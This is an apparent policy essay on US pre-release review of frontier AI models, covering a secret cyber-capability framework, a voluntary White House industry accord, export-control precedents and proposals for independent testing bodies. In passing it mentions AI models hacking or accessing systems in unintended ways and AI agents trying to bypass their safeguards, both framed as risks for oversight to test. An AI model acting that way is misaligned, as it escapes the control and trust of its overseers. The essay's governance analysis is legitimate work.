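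Officials could use this process for political ends, because they help choose who gets a powerful product first and publish no criteria, and the order gives companies no right of appeal. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in June of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Allen describes that dispute as retaliation for Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models, and says the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another.

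None of this proves that politics determined a release decision. The supply-chain label came from a different department, under different powers, and concerned government purchasing. An honest reviewer would also want to hold back a model with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's release was restricted too, although less severely, which counts slightly against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. With only two cases and no public threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fared worse because its model was more dangerous, because its safeguards were weaker or because officials disliked the company.

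Proving favoritism would require something like an internal message, or a long series of decisions in which friendly companies did better than hostile ones with similar test results. Secrecy prevents the second kind of evidence from building up. It also prevents officials who acted in good faith from showing that they did.

### The case for secrecy

The government mainly cited national security, telling Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage". It also cited a cybersecurity law, the confidentiality of business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

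Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti partly defends the secrecy because so little is known about how to test frontier AI. He compares the technology to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and accidents to make safe. He thinks the government isn't hiding a finished test, because none exists yet. He thinks the review is mostly useful for giving officials early notice of new cyber abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. He concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way.

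The two parts of that defence support different policies. If the tests are immature, publishing the procedure would reveal little to an enemy and let other researchers improve it. If the tests reveal valuable weaknesses in software, officials should protect those findings but could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

Secrecy might also prevent gaming, since a developer cannot stop just short of a threshold it doesn't know. But the order lets developers ask whether a model under development counts as covered. If the threshold lies on a 100-point scale, a developer could narrow it to about three points by submitting five well-chosen versions, because each yes-or-no answer halves the range (100/2⁵ ≈ 3). Large companies with many versions to submit are best placed to do this, and they also have the most to gain. Officials could reduce the problem by limiting the number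 of requests.

Smaller companies know much less about the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. The disadvantage to smaller companies may be modest for now, because the cyber vetting would focus on leading US products and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. But a growing company cannot plan a launch or reassure its investors without knowing when the exemption would end.

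### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any such review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What is publicly known | What she wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber abilities above a classified level | Public categories of ability, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides |
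| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no rule for when the clock starts, extensions or expiry | A maximum, after which the developer may release the model |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations | Published eligibility criteria |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | It has no enforceable right under the order | Written reasons, a path out of any restriction and an appeal to another authority |
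| What will the public learn, and when? | Neither side has to disclose results or participation | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

The order probably does worst on the fifth. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Outsiders don't know whether Astra counted as a covered model or whether the review changed its release. De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

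Her answer to the second question would limit discretion the most. A review would have to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons each time. If they did nothing, the developer could go ahead.

A developer could exploit that default by supplying information slowly until the deadline passes. US merger law addresses this problem. Companies planning a large merger generally notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they may proceed if officials have not acted. If officials ask for more information, a second 30-day period begins only once the companies have supplied it. The review period for an AI model could similarly begin only once the developer has handed over a working version that does not refuse harmful requests, along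 with the tools customers will use.

De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up whether its product needed a licence without learning how intelligence agencies would attack the product. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, alongside secret tests. She doesn't want computing power to define the risk, because it is a poor measure of danger.

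Export controls also show how companies respond to a published threshold. In October 2022 the U.S. government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance as its A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The chip was legal and still very useful for training AI. A year later the Commerce Department rewrote the rule and removed the data rate from its criteria.

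This is similar to the 89% lease, and a public AI threshold would probably lead to something similar. But everyone could see what Nvidia had done, including the officials who then changed the rule. If a company found a way under a secret threshold, the reviewers might be the only outsiders able to notice, and they might miss it.

Export control is a weaker template for appeals. A company can usually appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. If the government keeps using export-control powers to suspend models, answering De Mooy's fourth question will require new legislation.

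### The White House Accord

Unlike the secret framework, the accord of 29 September 2026 is public, but it contains almost nothing to measure a model against. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord has no legal force of its own. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to show exactly what the company had promised.

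The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's main terms. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this work. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the accord allows for governments to make these steps law later.

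None of the four steps includes a capability threshold or a finding that would stop a release. The most testable promise is that the controls will ensure models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single confirmed break-in would show that a company had failed to keep this promise, but the only consequence the accord sets is fixing the problem.

Trump later created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December the force met the signatories and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists, citing a White House statement.

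| Date | What the companies undertook |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The reported statement does not define "minimum". It could mean a single standard for all six companies, which would give the least willing signatory a lot of influence over how strict it was. Because the standards are "internal", it could equally mean that each company sets its own minimum. A company could then meet the deadline with a one-page policy requiring staff to review each model before launch.

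The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The board committee's compliance review is due by the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to review at its first meeting.

The accord refers to models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement refers to "unexpected" ones. Probably nobody intended a change in meaning, but the difference could matter too. A developer whose own tests had predicted a break-in could argue that it was unintended but not unexpected.

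The administration could fix most of this before the end of January by publishing a list of questions that every set of standards must address, such as which findings stop a release, who can overrule them and what the auditor may publish. The public could still compare the companies' answers if they differed.

An earlier voluntary agreement, the commitments companies made to President Biden in 2023, contained no explicit rules and had mixed results. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes progress on security, adversarial testing and watermarking, but less on public reporting of what systems could do. It is unclear how much of this the companies would have done anyway. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would stand by the commitments, only some said they would, so an agreement that depends on goodwill towards one administration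 may not outlast it.

### Who should have written the standard

Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, claims that safety advocates are partly to blame for the lack of a usable criterion because they had no standard ready when the government needed one. He has a point about numbers, since an official looking for a tested figure for "too dangerous to release" in June 2026 would not have found one that most specialists accepted. METR's template leaves its cut-offs blank, and the experts in the 2024 survey were lukewarm about quantitative thresholds.

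But the government could have borrowed much of the rest. The EU had finished its code of practice in July 2025, almost a year before Trump's order, and METR had already explained how to elicit a model's abilities, combine tests and handle unclear results. The federal government had itself begun this work in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Achiam's criticism also applies at least as much to developers, who have far more test data than advocates do. Meta used its position to argue against any fixed set of metrics, and xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. It is also hard to be sure that the government lacked a standard, because it has classified whatever it uses.

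The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models have reached it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with experience of classified work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

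The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they are more independent than an assessor hired by a developer. But they do depend on the government, and several work mainly for the Pentagon, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. They would therefore be better at catching a technical error or resisting a company than at resisting a minister. It would help to publish the assessor's recommendation whenever officials overruled it, even if the supporting evidence stayed secret. Writing the criteria for trusted partners would be a quick improvement in any case, because NIST could do it without revealing anything about the tests.

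Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body. Business Standard reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that he suggested submission could later become compulsory. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards. They would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less capable models from startups and universities.

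This would cover more dangers than Trump's order, which covers only cyber abilities. A shared body would also spread the work of writing tests across developers, which would help because Hassabis wants to update the tests every quarter. Under the drafting estimates used earlier, a new quarterly test would be worth writing only if it served more than ten decisions. If each developer made one decision a month, three developers would make nine a quarter, just too few, while four would make twelve. If the body kept the format and replaced only the tasks, the six decisions from two developers could justify each update.

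Frequent updates mean that the tests can change during a review. If developers submitted models evenly through the year and each review took 30 days, this would happen in about a third of reviews. As with company frameworks, the version in force when a review starts should apply until it ends, though a developer could still time its submission to get the easier test. The body that sets the tests would also have to decide who may vote on them, and Hassabis's own company would be among those tested.
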